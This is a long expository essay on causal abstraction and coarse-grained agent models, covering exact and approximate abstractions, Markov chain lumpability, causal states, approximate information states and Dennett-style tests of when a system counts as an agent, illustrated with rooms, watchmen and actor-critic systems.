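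A coarser model replaces L and R with the average temperature T, and the heater is on if T is below 20. To find out whether this is a good model of the room, we have to compare the two models' predictions about interventions.

### Two routes to the same answer

We can predict the coarse effects of an intervention in two ways. We can work out its effects in the detailed model and then simplify the result, or we can translate the intervention into coarse terms and work out its effects in the coarse model. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if both methods give the same probabilities for every intervention we allow.

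Their example of a failure is total cholesterol. Some early studies found that diets that raised it increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. According to current medical opinion, LDL cholesterol is bad for the heart and HDL cholesterol is good for it. A diet can raise the total by raising either kind, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease, and no model that includes only the total can match the detailed one.

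In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformations are too easy to find. Suppose that in one model X₂ copies X₁ and we may intervene only on X₁. In a second model the two variables are unrelated, and we may intervene only by setting both to the same value. If we pair "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", each model is an exact transformation of the other, although X₁ affects X₂ only in the first. A convenient choice of probabilities can also hide differences between models. If two unrelated models each have one context with probability 1 and allow no interventions, each counts as an exact transformation of the other. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replies that its framework avoids this problem because it requires interventions to match independently of the probabilities.

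Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to let the map between states determine which interventions correspond, and to require agreement in every context. Their condition for an exact causal abstraction is

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every allowed intervention i. Here M_L(u, i) is the state that the detailed model gives, and M_H does the same for the coarse model. The maps τ, τ_U and ω simplify states, contexts and interventions, and τ has to be surjective, like the map p from detailed to coarse worlds.

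In the room, an intervention that sets only L has no counterpart in the coarse model, because it doesn't fix the average. We therefore allow interventions on the temperature only if they set both halves. If a perfect fan always keeps the halves at the same temperature, the coarse model is exact. But if the left half can be at 25 degrees and the right half at 5, the average is 15, so the coarse model predicts that the heater is on, when it is actually off.

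A coarsened Cartesian frame can't go wrong in this way because it only relabels the detailed frame's outcomes, whereas a coarse causal model has its own equations, which can be false.

### Worst-case and average error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, hold that coarse models in science are generally only approximate. One of their examples is a model of El Niño, which summarises winds and sea temperatures across a grid of places in the Pacific with two variables. Its predictions are informative but not perfect. To measure the error, they choose a distance d_H between coarse states and define

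d(M_L, M_H) = min_{τ_U} max_{i, u} d_H(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))).

The error is the largest distance between the results of the two routes over all interventions and contexts, using the translation of contexts that makes this distance smallest. M_H is an α-approximate abstraction if the error is at most α, and α = 0 gives the exact definition.

This is a worst-case error, so one strange intervention can determine it. Beckers and colleagues mention setting a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A real heater with a fan would almost never do this, so they also define an error that averages over the ways of carrying out a coarse intervention, weighted by their likelihood. They still take the maximum over the coarse interventions.

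How much this helps depends on the coarse intervention. Suppose that when we set the room's average temperature, the left half almost always ends up 0.2 degrees above or below that average, with equal probability. We count a wrong prediction about the heater as an error of 1. If we set the average to 15 degrees, the coarse model is almost always right. If we set it to 19.9, the left half is at 19.7 or 20.1, and the coarse model is wrong half the time. If only one target temperature in fifty is that close to 20, averaging over the targets as well gives a much smaller error.

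| What we average over | Approximate error |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1 |
| ways of carrying out each coarse intervention | 0.5 |
| ways of carrying them out, and coarse interventions | 0.01 |

All three figures describe the same two models. The last is the most useful if the targets are typical of what people will do to the room. But the worst case matters if someone may be trying to make the coarse model fail, because they can choose 19.9 or heat one corner.

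Beckers and colleagues also define the probability that a prediction is wrong by at least some amount β. This combines a failure rate and a distance, the two kinds of tolerance used for control and observation.

Simplifying a model can also magnify an existing error. Suppose an approximate description of the room puts the left half at 19.9 degrees instead of 20, an error of 0.1. If that difference changes whether the heater is on, and we then keep only the heater's state, the error becomes 1, the largest possible. Beckers and colleagues prove that the error after exact simplification is at most k times the original error, where k is the largest factor by which the simplification multiplies any difference between the two detailed models' results. In this example k is at least 10.

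More recent papers still combine errors in different ways. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) uses the largest error over all sets of coarse variables. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines errors across environments and interventions, with a probability for each intervention. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) also uses a distribution over interventions, and learns the coarse model from data. It proves that, under regularity conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to the quantity the learning method minimises.

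To handle coarse variables that lose information, *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) first groups the detailed variables without merging any of their values, then projects the result onto the coarser variables. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) tests error measures, such as the mean squared error for deterministic models, on simulated systems.

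### Agents as mechanisms that respond

None of these definitions mentions agents. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) add them in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, partly because they worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of the systems has. They take a behavioural view, on which a group is an agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does.

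Their models have two layers. Object variables, such as the temperature and the state of the heater, describe what happens. Each object variable has a mechanism variable, which describes how its value comes about, such as the thermostat's rule for switching the heater on. Mechanisms can depend on one another. For example, if somebody replaces the heater with a cooling unit, an engineer might rewire the thermostat to switch the unit on when the room is warm. The thermostat's rule would then depend on whether the device heats or cools the room.

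Mechanisms can depend on each other in a circle, as when two people each choose a plan in response to the other's. A solution is a setting of the mechanisms in which each one fits all the others. If each person chooses the best plan given the other's plan, the solutions are the Nash equilibria of game theory, and there may be several.

A mechanism is an agent with utility function U if its rule is a rational response to every possible setting of the other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best responses, where the rule must maximise the expected value of U given the other mechanisms. This condition is demanding because it covers settings that never occur.

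Every mechanism also trivially satisfies the definition of an agent if U is constant, because every rule then maximises U. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that describing a mechanism this way leads to no false predictions, but no interesting ones either. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given the same inputs, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

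This excludes a thermostat whose wiring never changes, because it would switch on in a cold room even if that made the room colder. It still passes the test based on plasticity and potential empowerment, which doesn't depend on whether the thermostat's rule would change. If our model includes the engineer who would rewire the thermostat, its mechanism does respond, and the thermostat can count as a non-trivial agent.

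However, the condition doesn't exclude constant utilities, even though they are the reason for introducing it. Suppose that fitting a cooling unit jolts the thermostat and leaves it permanently off. The thermostat's behaviour then differs between two settings of another mechanism, and its response is rational for a constant utility, as any response would be, so it counts as a non-trivial agent. To exclude such cases, we would also have to require that the utility rule out some possible responses.

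### A whole that maximises reward when neither part does

Jørgensen and colleagues apply their definitions to actor-critic systems, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action. The critic's utility depends on how accurate its prediction is. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, not the reward itself.

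The simplest version has two actions and two states. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. State 1 brings a reward with probability 0.9, and state 0 with probability 0.1. The critic predicts a reward with probability 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If we intervene to swap the two states' reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor chooses action 0.

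The coarse model leaves out the critic and its predictions. Its one agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward, which is action 1 at first and action 0 after the swap, as in the detailed model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all values of these probabilities, so the coarse model is an exact abstraction.

An existing test, which looks for incentives in a diagram of a single agent's decision, suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state, yet the system as a whole seems to have one. The coarse model accounts for this incentive because its agent's utility is the reward, which depends on the state. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested this coarse model in 2023, but without an argument for it.

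The result depends on the critic being right about both actions. An actual critic with this utility may have no reason to be right about an action the actor never takes. Suppose the actor always takes action 0 in the original example, and the critic predicts 0.26 for action 0 and zero for action 1. The actor has no reason to switch, and the critic can't improve its accuracy because its prediction for action 1 is never tested. Both respond rationally, but the system misses the larger reward from action 1. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by writing the correct prediction for both actions into the critic's mechanism.

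The match also covers only interventions that the coarse model can represent. If someone tampers with the critic so that it ranks the actions in reverse, the actor chooses the worse one. The coarse model has no critic, so it can't represent this intervention.

Two agents with the same utility may fail to form a single agent. Suppose each picks 0 or 1, and each gets 1 point if both pick 0, 2 points if both pick 1, and nothing if they differ. Both picking 1 is an equilibrium, but so is both picking 0, because neither can do better by changing alone. A single agent that made both choices would always get the 2 points. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the pair doesn't form one best-responding agent. It does form one if each member assumes, when deciding, that the other will adapt to its choice. The actor and critic show that two agents can also act as one without sharing a goal.

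### Can agency appear when the parts don't respond?

If coarse agents can have goals that none of their parts has, it would be useful to know when this can't happen. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a first result of this kind, their Proposition 16. Let S\* be a variable in the coarse model. According to the proposition, S\*'s mechanism is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

- the coarse model is an exact abstraction, and every setting of a coarse mechanism corresponds to at least one setting in the detailed model;
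- the coarse model merges no values of the variables that directly affect S\*;
- the mechanisms that correspond to S\* in the detailed model never respond to anything.

The idea is that combining fixed parts can't produce something that responds. The second condition matters because merging a fixed rule's inputs can make the rule look variable. Suppose a thermostat switches the heater on at 18 degrees but not at 19, and both temperatures count as "cold" in the coarse model. In an icy climate most cold readings are 18, so the heater is usually on when it is cold. In a mild climate most are 19, so the heater is usually off when it is cold. In the coarse model, the thermostat seems to change its behaviour with the climate, although its rule stays the same.

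But the proposition is false as stated, because the coarse model may leave out a part that does respond. Suppose a controller signals a valve to take whichever position earns a reward, and the valve always obeys. The coarse model leaves out the controller and treats the valve as choosing the rewarded position. It matches the detailed model if we change which position earns the reward or hold the valve open or shut. Nothing directly affects the valve in the coarse model, so there are no inputs to merge, and the valve's own mechanism is fixed. All three conditions hold, yet the coarse valve responds to changes in the reward and is a non-trivial agent.

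The proof doesn't account for this case. It assumes that if the mechanisms behind S\* are fixed, the parts behind S\* behave in a way that depends only on the detailed counterparts of whatever directly affects S\*. But the valve's behaviour also depends on the controller, which has no counterpart in the coarse model. We can repair the proposition by adding two requirements. The parts behind S\* may be directly affected only by each other and by those detailed counterparts, and they may not affect the counterparts in turn. The repaired version is less useful for systems whose inner workings we don't know, because we must first make sure that the coarse model leaves out no responsive part.

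### Countries as agents

Exact matches are rare, so Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation to measure approximate ones. It has five countries and 1,000 citizens, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility

a·q_c − b·q_c² − d·Q²,

where q_c is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total. The interventions reduce a, which starts between 0.35 and 0.65, by up to 0.1 for each citizen, as a tax or a campaign might.

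The coarse model has five agents, one for each country. Each has a utility of the same form, A·q_c − B·q_c² − D·Q². If every country chooses its best response to the others, then

q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c·Q, where α_c = A/B and δ_c = D/B.

To translate interventions into coarse terms, Jørgensen and colleagues first estimated each δ_c. They then trained a neural network that takes the interventions on all 1,000 citizens and outputs a value of α_c for each country. They used 1,000 random interventions for training and another 500 for testing.

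The experiments used three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, it chooses the median of the citizens' preferred levels. Under the third rule, a randomly selected citizen decides. The baseline prediction is that the intervention changes nothing. The errors are mean absolute errors in pollution, added up over the five countries.

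| Voting rule | Baseline error | Agent-model error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

Jørgensen and colleagues read these figures as degrees of collective agency. On this reading, 88.6 per cent means that treating each country as one agent removes 88.6 per cent of the error from ignoring the intervention. It doesn't mean that a country is 88.6 per cent of an agent, or behaves like one 88.6 per cent of the time. The percentage also depends on which interventions they sampled, because ignoring the intervention is a harder baseline to beat if most interventions change very little.

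Under VCG, the coarse model can match the detailed one perfectly, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form of the country's utility. The error of 0.062 therefore comes from the neural network's imperfect training, not from the country failing to act as one agent. It shows how well the method finds an agent that we know is there.

The random dictator is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because the coarse model could match the detailed one exactly if it recorded who the dictators are. Once they are known, each country behaves exactly like an agent with its dictator's utility. The coarse model fails because it leaves this information out, and no single prediction can fit results that vary with a random draw.

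A more serious problem is that the model can fit countries that aren't agents. Any five pollution levels q_c, with total Q, are the equilibrium of the coarse model if we set α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c·Q) for each country. The neural network can choose each α_c freely using all the interventions, so a perfect network could reproduce any rule that determines pollution from the interventions, including one that set each country's pollution by a fixed formula and ignored everybody's preferences. The low errors therefore show that pollution under VCG and median voting is predictable from the interventions, but not that the countries are agents.

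The test would be stronger if each country's α_c could depend only on interventions on its own citizens. The model would then have to use a fixed utility function to predict how a country reacts when others change their pollution. The model would still succeed under VCG voting, because α_c is the sum of the citizens' remaining a's divided by the sum of their b's. It might do worse under median voting, because a different citizen can have the median preference when other countries' pollution changes.

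Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realistic assumptions. In particular, they chose the form of the countries' utilities and assumed that interventions change α_c but not δ_c, which they know to be true only for VCG. They think the right measure of approximate abstraction depends on the application.

### Fine and coarse variables in one model

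Causal abstraction keeps the detailed and coarse variables in separate models and connects them with a map. The usual causal diagrams can't represent both sets of variables together. Suppose a slightly inaccurate display shows the average temperature T of the room. Once we know T, learning L and R gives us no more information about the display. Once we know L and R, learning T gives us no more information about it, because L and R determine T. The rules for reading independence from a causal diagram would then imply that the display is independent of all three temperatures, which is false.

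In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) suggest that this limitation is one reason why causal abstraction needs separate models. Their alternative, a restatement of Garrabrant's finite factored sets, describes the set of possible worlds as a product of factors, Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ, where each factor is an independent source of variation. Any function of the world is a variable, whether detailed or coarse. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

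Suppose L and R vary independently, so each is a factor. The four variables of the room then have these histories:

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| left temperature L | L |
| right temperature R | R |
| average temperature T | L, R |
| heater H | L |

The heater is structurally independent of the right half of the room but not of the average. We can therefore say in a single model that the heater follows the left half and is related to the average only because the average includes the left half. We can't say this in the coarse causal model of the room, in which the average controls the heater.

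Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities for the separate factors. Requiring this for every choice rules out independence that holds only by coincidence, for particular probabilities. If we toss two fair coins, for example, whether they match is statistically independent of how the first one lands. But if the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, seeing the first coin slightly changes the chance of a match. The first coin and the match share a factor, so they are not structurally independent.

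The definition extends to independence given a third variable, though knowing that variable can link factors that were separate. If we know the average temperature, for example, learning L also tells us R. Histories also define an order in time. One variable comes before another, or at the same time, if its history is contained in the other's, because everything that settles the second then also settles the first. The heater, for example, comes before the average temperature. For variables in an ordinary causal diagram, this order matches the direction of the arrows.

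Coarsening a variable can't add anything to its history, since the factors that determine the variable also determine every coarser version of it. So two structurally independent variables stay structurally independent however coarsely we describe them. But two variables that are independent given a third may not be independent given a coarser version of it, just as coarsening a boundary can create a leak.

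The framework does not yet contain options or utilities, and Jørgensen and colleagues leave translating their theory of agents into it to future work. The framework is also exact, so a factor belongs to a variable's history however small its influence. Suppose both halves of the room are always at a whole number of degrees between 0 and 40, and the sensor's reading is L plus a thousandth of R. The reading then depends on the right half's temperature, so the two are no longer structurally independent. Rounding the reading down to whole degrees gives L again and restores the independence.

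## How much detail can be dropped before predictions about the agent fail?

A coarse model can agree with a detailed one under every intervention at a single moment and still make wrong predictions when we run it forward, using each prediction as the input to the next. Running it forward works only if the coarse state of the agent and its world has its own dynamics, meaning the present coarse state alone determines the probabilities of the next one.

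### Merging the states of a watchman

Suppose a night watchman is either on patrol or asleep. He is equally likely to wake up rested or tired, and he stays that way until he next goes to sleep. A detailed model has three states (asleep, on patrol and rested, on patrol and tired), and the table gives the chance of each state an hour later.

| Now | Rested, on patrol | Tired, on patrol | Asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
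| rested, on patrol | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| tired, on patrol | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| asleep | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next step depend only on the present state. A coarse model merges the two patrol states. A Markov chain is lumpable for a given partition if all the detailed states in a cell have the same chance of moving to each other cell. If P(x, z) is the chance of going from x to z, this means that

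Σ P(x, z) = Σ P(y, z)

for any x and y in the same cell and every cell D, where both sums run over the states z in D.

If rested and tired watchmen both lay down with probability 0.15, the chain would be lumpable. The merged states would form a two-state Markov chain, and knowing how tired the watchman was would not help predict when he sleeps. This would hold even if tired watchmen could become rested during a patrol, because lumpability depends only on the total probability of moving from each state into each cell.

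### A near miss

In the table, the two patrol states lead to sleep with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, so the chain isn't lumpable. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) defines the lumping error as the difference between two merged states' chances of moving to a given cell, and calls a chain ε-lumpable if no such difference exceeds ε. The watchman's chain is 0.1-lumpable. If the coarse model uses the midpoint, 0.15, as the chance of sleep, its prediction for the next hour is off by 0.05 in either patrol state.

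We can bound the error over several hours by running the real watchman and the coarse model side by side, with the same random numbers as far as possible. If they agree on whether he is on patrol, they disagree an hour later with probability at most 0.05. They therefore agree throughout four hours with probability at least 0.95⁴, so the coarse model's probability for any event in those four hours is off by at most 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19. The actual error may be smaller. A rested watchman stays on patrol for all four hours with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, while the coarse model gives 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52, which is 0.13 too low.

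If we accept an error of up to 0.2, this bound guarantees that the coarse model of the watchman is accurate enough for four hours. With an hourly error of 0.005, the guarantee would last 44 hours. A coarse agent can therefore be real over short horizons, in the sense that its state is all we need for good predictions, but not over longer ones.

The coarse model's accuracy over long horizons depends on how long the hidden difference lasts. The model predicts an average patrol of 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 hours, but rested watchmen average 10 hours and tired ones 5, so patrols average 7.5. The coarse state also omits how long the watchman has been up, which would help predict when he lies down. After ten hours on patrol he is probably rested, since most tired watchmen would have lain down by then, and his chance of lying down in the next hour is about 0.12.

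Now suppose that a coin toss decides every hour whether a watchman on patrol is rested or tired for the next one. The chain still isn't lumpable, because his present tiredness still affects the next hour. But if he is still on patrol an hour from now, his chance of lying down in the hour after that is exactly 0.15, whether he is rested or tired now, so the error no longer builds up.

This version meets a different condition, which *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) calls exact lumpability. For any two merged states, the probabilities of entering them from the states in a given cell must add up to the same total. The coarse predictions are then exact if the merged states are equally likely at the start. The paper also allows these totals to differ by up to some ε, and shows how to choose ε in advance to guarantee that the coarse model's error stays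 within a desired limit.

Merging the states of a Markov chain may produce a process that is not a Markov chain. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) studies this problem in models of many interacting agents. It converts the merged process back into a Markov chain on the detailed states and measures the error as the information-theoretic divergence per step between this chain and the original. The error falls as merging requires a higher order of symmetry.

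### Causal states

If the present coarse state isn't enough for prediction, we can keep a record of the past. Computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store information, identifies the smallest record that loses nothing. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

Pr(future | h) = Pr(future | h′)

for every possible future. Any other record that predicts as well must be at least as detailed as the causal states. The present causal state and the next event together determine the next causal state, so we can update the record without going back to the full history. Despite the name, the definition concerns only prediction.

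Suppose we can see whether the watchman is up but not whether he is tired. In the version with hourly coin tosses, there are two causal states, on patrol and asleep. In the original version, his chance of lying down is 0.150 when he has just got up, 0.147 after an hour on patrol, 0.144 after two hours, and so on towards 0.1. Each length of patrol is a separate causal state, so leaving out his tiredness increases the number of states in the exact description from three to infinitely many.

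### Three models of one interaction

With an agent and an environment, we also have to say what we want to predict. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three models, each with its own way of sorting histories of actions and observations into causal states:

- the environment model groups histories that give the same predictions of future observations, for every sequence of future actions;
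- the agent model groups histories that give the same predictions of future actions, for every sequence of future observations;
- the joint model groups histories that give the same predictions of the actions and observations that the two will actually produce together.

The main example is a box that contains a hidden bit. At each step, the agent can reset the bit, which replaces it with the result of a fair coin toss, or hold it, which leaves it unchanged. The agent then gets a reading of the bit. The reading is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, which we will set to 0.1.

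The agent is a simple controller with three memory states, α, β and γ:

- in α it resets the bit and goes to β;
- in β it holds the bit, then goes to γ if the reading is 1 and back to α if it is 0;
- in γ it holds the bit once more and goes back to α.

The environment model has to cover every sequence of actions, including a thousand holds in a row. If the reading after a reset is 1, the odds that the bit is 1 are 9 to 1. Each further reading of 1 while the agent holds the bit multiplies the odds by 9, and each reading of 0 divides them by 9, so the odds can be 9 to 1, 81 to 1, 729 to 1 and so on without limit. If the bit is 1 with probability p, the next reading under another hold is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, which is 0.820, 0.890 and 0.899 for those three odds. Each value of the odds gives a different prediction, so the environment model has infinitely many states.

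This controller never holds the bit more than twice in a row, which limits the odds that matter. The joint model needs only five states:

| Controller's memory | Last readings | Next action | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | any | reset | 0.50 |
| β | 1 | hold | 0.82 |
| β | 0 | hold | 0.18 |
| γ | 1, then 1 | hold | 0.89 |
| γ | 0, then 1 | hold | 0.50 |

In α, the earlier readings don't matter because the controller is about to replace the bit. The first and last rows have the same chance of a 1 but different next actions.

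The joint model describes the agent and the environment together. To get a model of the environment alone that is still small, Baltieri and colleagues restrict the environment model to interactions that can occur. After each history, the restricted model gives the usual predictions for any action the agent might take. For an action the agent never takes at that point, the model outputs a failure symbol then and at every later step. In the example, this adds a sixth state.

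| Model | Number of states |
|---|---|
| environment, all actions | infinite |
| agent, all observations | 3 |
| joint | 5 |
| environment, restricted | 6 |
| agent, restricted | 4 |

Restricting the agent model merges nothing here, because either reading is always possible, so it only adds a failure state.

Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model always determines the restricted environment model, whose states, apart from the failure state, are joint states or groups of them. The restricted model can therefore have at most one more state than the joint model, and it can have fewer. Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella nine times in ten on anxious days and one time in ten on calm days, and mood affects nothing else. The joint model has to record the commuter's mood, but the restricted environment model doesn't, because the commuter may take or leave the umbrella on either kind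 of day.

### What the restricted model leaves out

The restricted model doesn't predict the results of actions the agent never takes. In the example, it gives only the failure symbol for a third hold or a second reset in a row. A box that exploded on the third hold in a row but otherwise behaved the same would have an identical restricted model. Someone who has only watched this controller can't tell the two boxes apart or work out whether a controller that held the bit for longer would do better.

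Control, observation and potential empowerment all depend on options that the agent may never take. A small model can therefore describe exactly what the agent and its surroundings do together, yet be useless for working out what the agent could do.

The restricted model is also small only if the agent never makes a mistake. Suppose the controller has a one-in-a-million chance of holding the bit when it should reset it. Arbitrarily long runs of holds then have a positive probability, so the restricted model has to predict their results and needs infinitely many states. A tolerance fixes this, as it does for the meteor's effect on the commuter's control. The five joint states still predict everything correctly until the first mistake, which on average takes a million attempted resets.

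### Planning on an imperfect summary

To choose well, an agent needs only a summary of its history that gives the expected reward of each action and the probability of each possible next value of the summary. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, call such a summary an information state and prove that an agent loses nothing by planning with it. In one of their examples, a machine wears out and its owner can learn its condition only by inspecting it. An information state for this problem consists of the condition the owner last left the machine in and the time since then.

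An information state can leave out details that a causal state must include. If a television shows a film that has no bearing on any reward, the agent can ignore it, but a model that predicts every observation has to keep track of the film.

In an approximate information state, both kinds of prediction may be slightly wrong. The expected rewards may be off by up to ε, and the predicted distribution over the next summary may be up to δ away from the true one. Subramanian and colleagues bound how much an agent can lose by planning with such a summary. When the summary merges states that the agent could have told apart, one version of the bound is

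V(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + γδ·span(r)/(1 − γ)².

The terms mean the following:

- V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards under the best possible policy, which uses all the detail;
- V^π(s) is the expected total under the policy that looks best according to the summary;
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1, so that a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as one now;
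- δ adds up the absolute errors in the probabilities of the next summary, which makes it twice the usual total variation distance;
- span(r) is the difference between the largest and the smallest reward.

The first term adds up the reward errors over the whole future. The factor of 2 appears because the summary may overestimate the value of the policy the agent picks and underestimate the value of the best one. In the second term, 1 − γ is squared because a wrong prediction of the next summary can affect every later reward.

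We can apply the bound to an employer who uses the two-state model of the watchman to decide each hour whether to phone him. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on whether the watchman is on patrol and whether the employer phones, so ε is 0. Suppose also that, whatever the employer does, the model's probability that the watchman will be on patrol an hour later is off by at most 0.05. Its probability that he will be asleep is off by the same amount, so δ is 0.1.

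| γ | Effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Bound on the loss | Largest possible total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 hours | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 hours | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 hours | 990 | 100 |

The coarse model of the watchman is good enough for an employer who looks only a couple of hours ahead. For horizons of 11 hours or more, the bound on the employer's loss is no longer informative, because it is at least as large as the most anyone could lose. The actual loss may still be small. For example, if phoning is worthwhile whether the watchman is rested or tired, the employer loses nothing by not knowing which he is.

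Earlier bounds were looser. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies agents that merge nearly identical states, because in many environments no two states are exactly alike. If merged states have rewards and transition probabilities within ε of each other, the paper's bound on the loss has (1 − γ)³ in the denominator. Subramanian and colleagues improve on this bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

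Abel and colleagues also consider merging two states if each action has nearly the same value in both, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. If these values differ by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². This rule can merge states with completely different futures, provided those futures are about equally good. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.05.

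All these bounds assume probabilities. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the loss is also bounded without probabilities, when the agent plans for the worst case. The paper describes its learning example as a toy problem and leaves open how to build good summaries other than by rounding the state.

An agent whose choices lose little value can still be hard to predict. Suppose a commuter can take a 30-minute route or a 31-minute route, and plans with a summary that ranks them the wrong way round. The commuter loses only one minute a day, but somebody who predicts the route by assuming the best choice will be wrong every day. The bounds limit how much worse an agent's choices can be, but when two options are nearly equal in value, a tiny error in the summary can decide which one the agent takes.

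## Can almost anything be called an agent under a loose enough standard?

The more error we allow in the definition of an agent, the more systems qualify, and the same is true of freedom in how we describe them. If we can also choose a system's goals and beliefs to fit its behaviour, almost anything qualifies. A rock lying in a field perfectly satisfies the goal of staying put, and a rock rolling down a hill behaves as if it wants to reach the bottom. These descriptions are consistent, because a constant utility function makes every act rational and an agent with only one option trivially observes everything. To exclude them, we need a further condition that separates good descriptions from empty ones. Most attempts to find one start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

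### Descriptions that are worth their cost

Dennett distinguishes several ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description. He draws on Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, which counts a series as random if no such shorter description exists.

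His first example is a set of pictures with 900 dots each, in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones. A program adds noise to each picture by flipping some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but we can instead describe the alternating blocks in a few bits and list the flipped dots. If the noise flips each dot with probability q, that list takes about 900·h(q) bits, where h(q) is the entropy of an event with probability q.

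| Noise | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

With 50 per cent noise, mentioning the stripes does not make a description of the data any shorter. The data then contain no pattern, even though the same program made the picture.

Dennett's second example comes from the Game of Life. One can build a general-purpose computer on its grid from gliders and other patterns, using about 10¹³ cells, and program it to play chess. Someone could predict its next move by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out which move would be best. The second method takes far less computation but is sometimes wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. Dennett thinks it can be sensible to accept such errors. How many we should accept depends on how dangerous they are and how much calculation we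 can do.

The rock fails this test. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that anyone who says a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is at the other extreme. It can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead, but describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

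### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule exactly

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) replaces the comparison of predictions with a test of consistency. It treats a system as a machine with an internal state m and an output ω(m) that depends only on that state. Each input i moves the machine to a new state, possibly at random. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent earns rewards that depend on a hidden state of the world that it observes only through imperfect signals.

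To interpret a machine as an agent, we choose a POMDP and assign to each machine state m a belief ψ(m), which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- when the machine goes from m to m′ on receiving i, the new belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives, ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m) / Σ κ(h″, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m);
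- the output ω(m) is the best action for someone who holds the belief ψ(m).

Here κ gives the probability of the next hidden state and the input, given the current hidden state h and the machine's action. The upper sum is over h, and the lower sum is over h and h″. The machine's beliefs need only be consistent with one another, so they may describe a world quite unlike its real surroundings.

For example, suppose a machine has to guess a hidden bit from readings that are right nine times in ten. It adds 1 to a counter for each reading of 1, subtracts 1 for each reading of 0, and guesses 1 when the count is positive. We can interpret a count of n as the belief that the odds are 9ⁿ to 1 in favour of the bit being 1. Each reading of 1 multiplies the odds by 9, so the machine follows Bayes' rule exactly.

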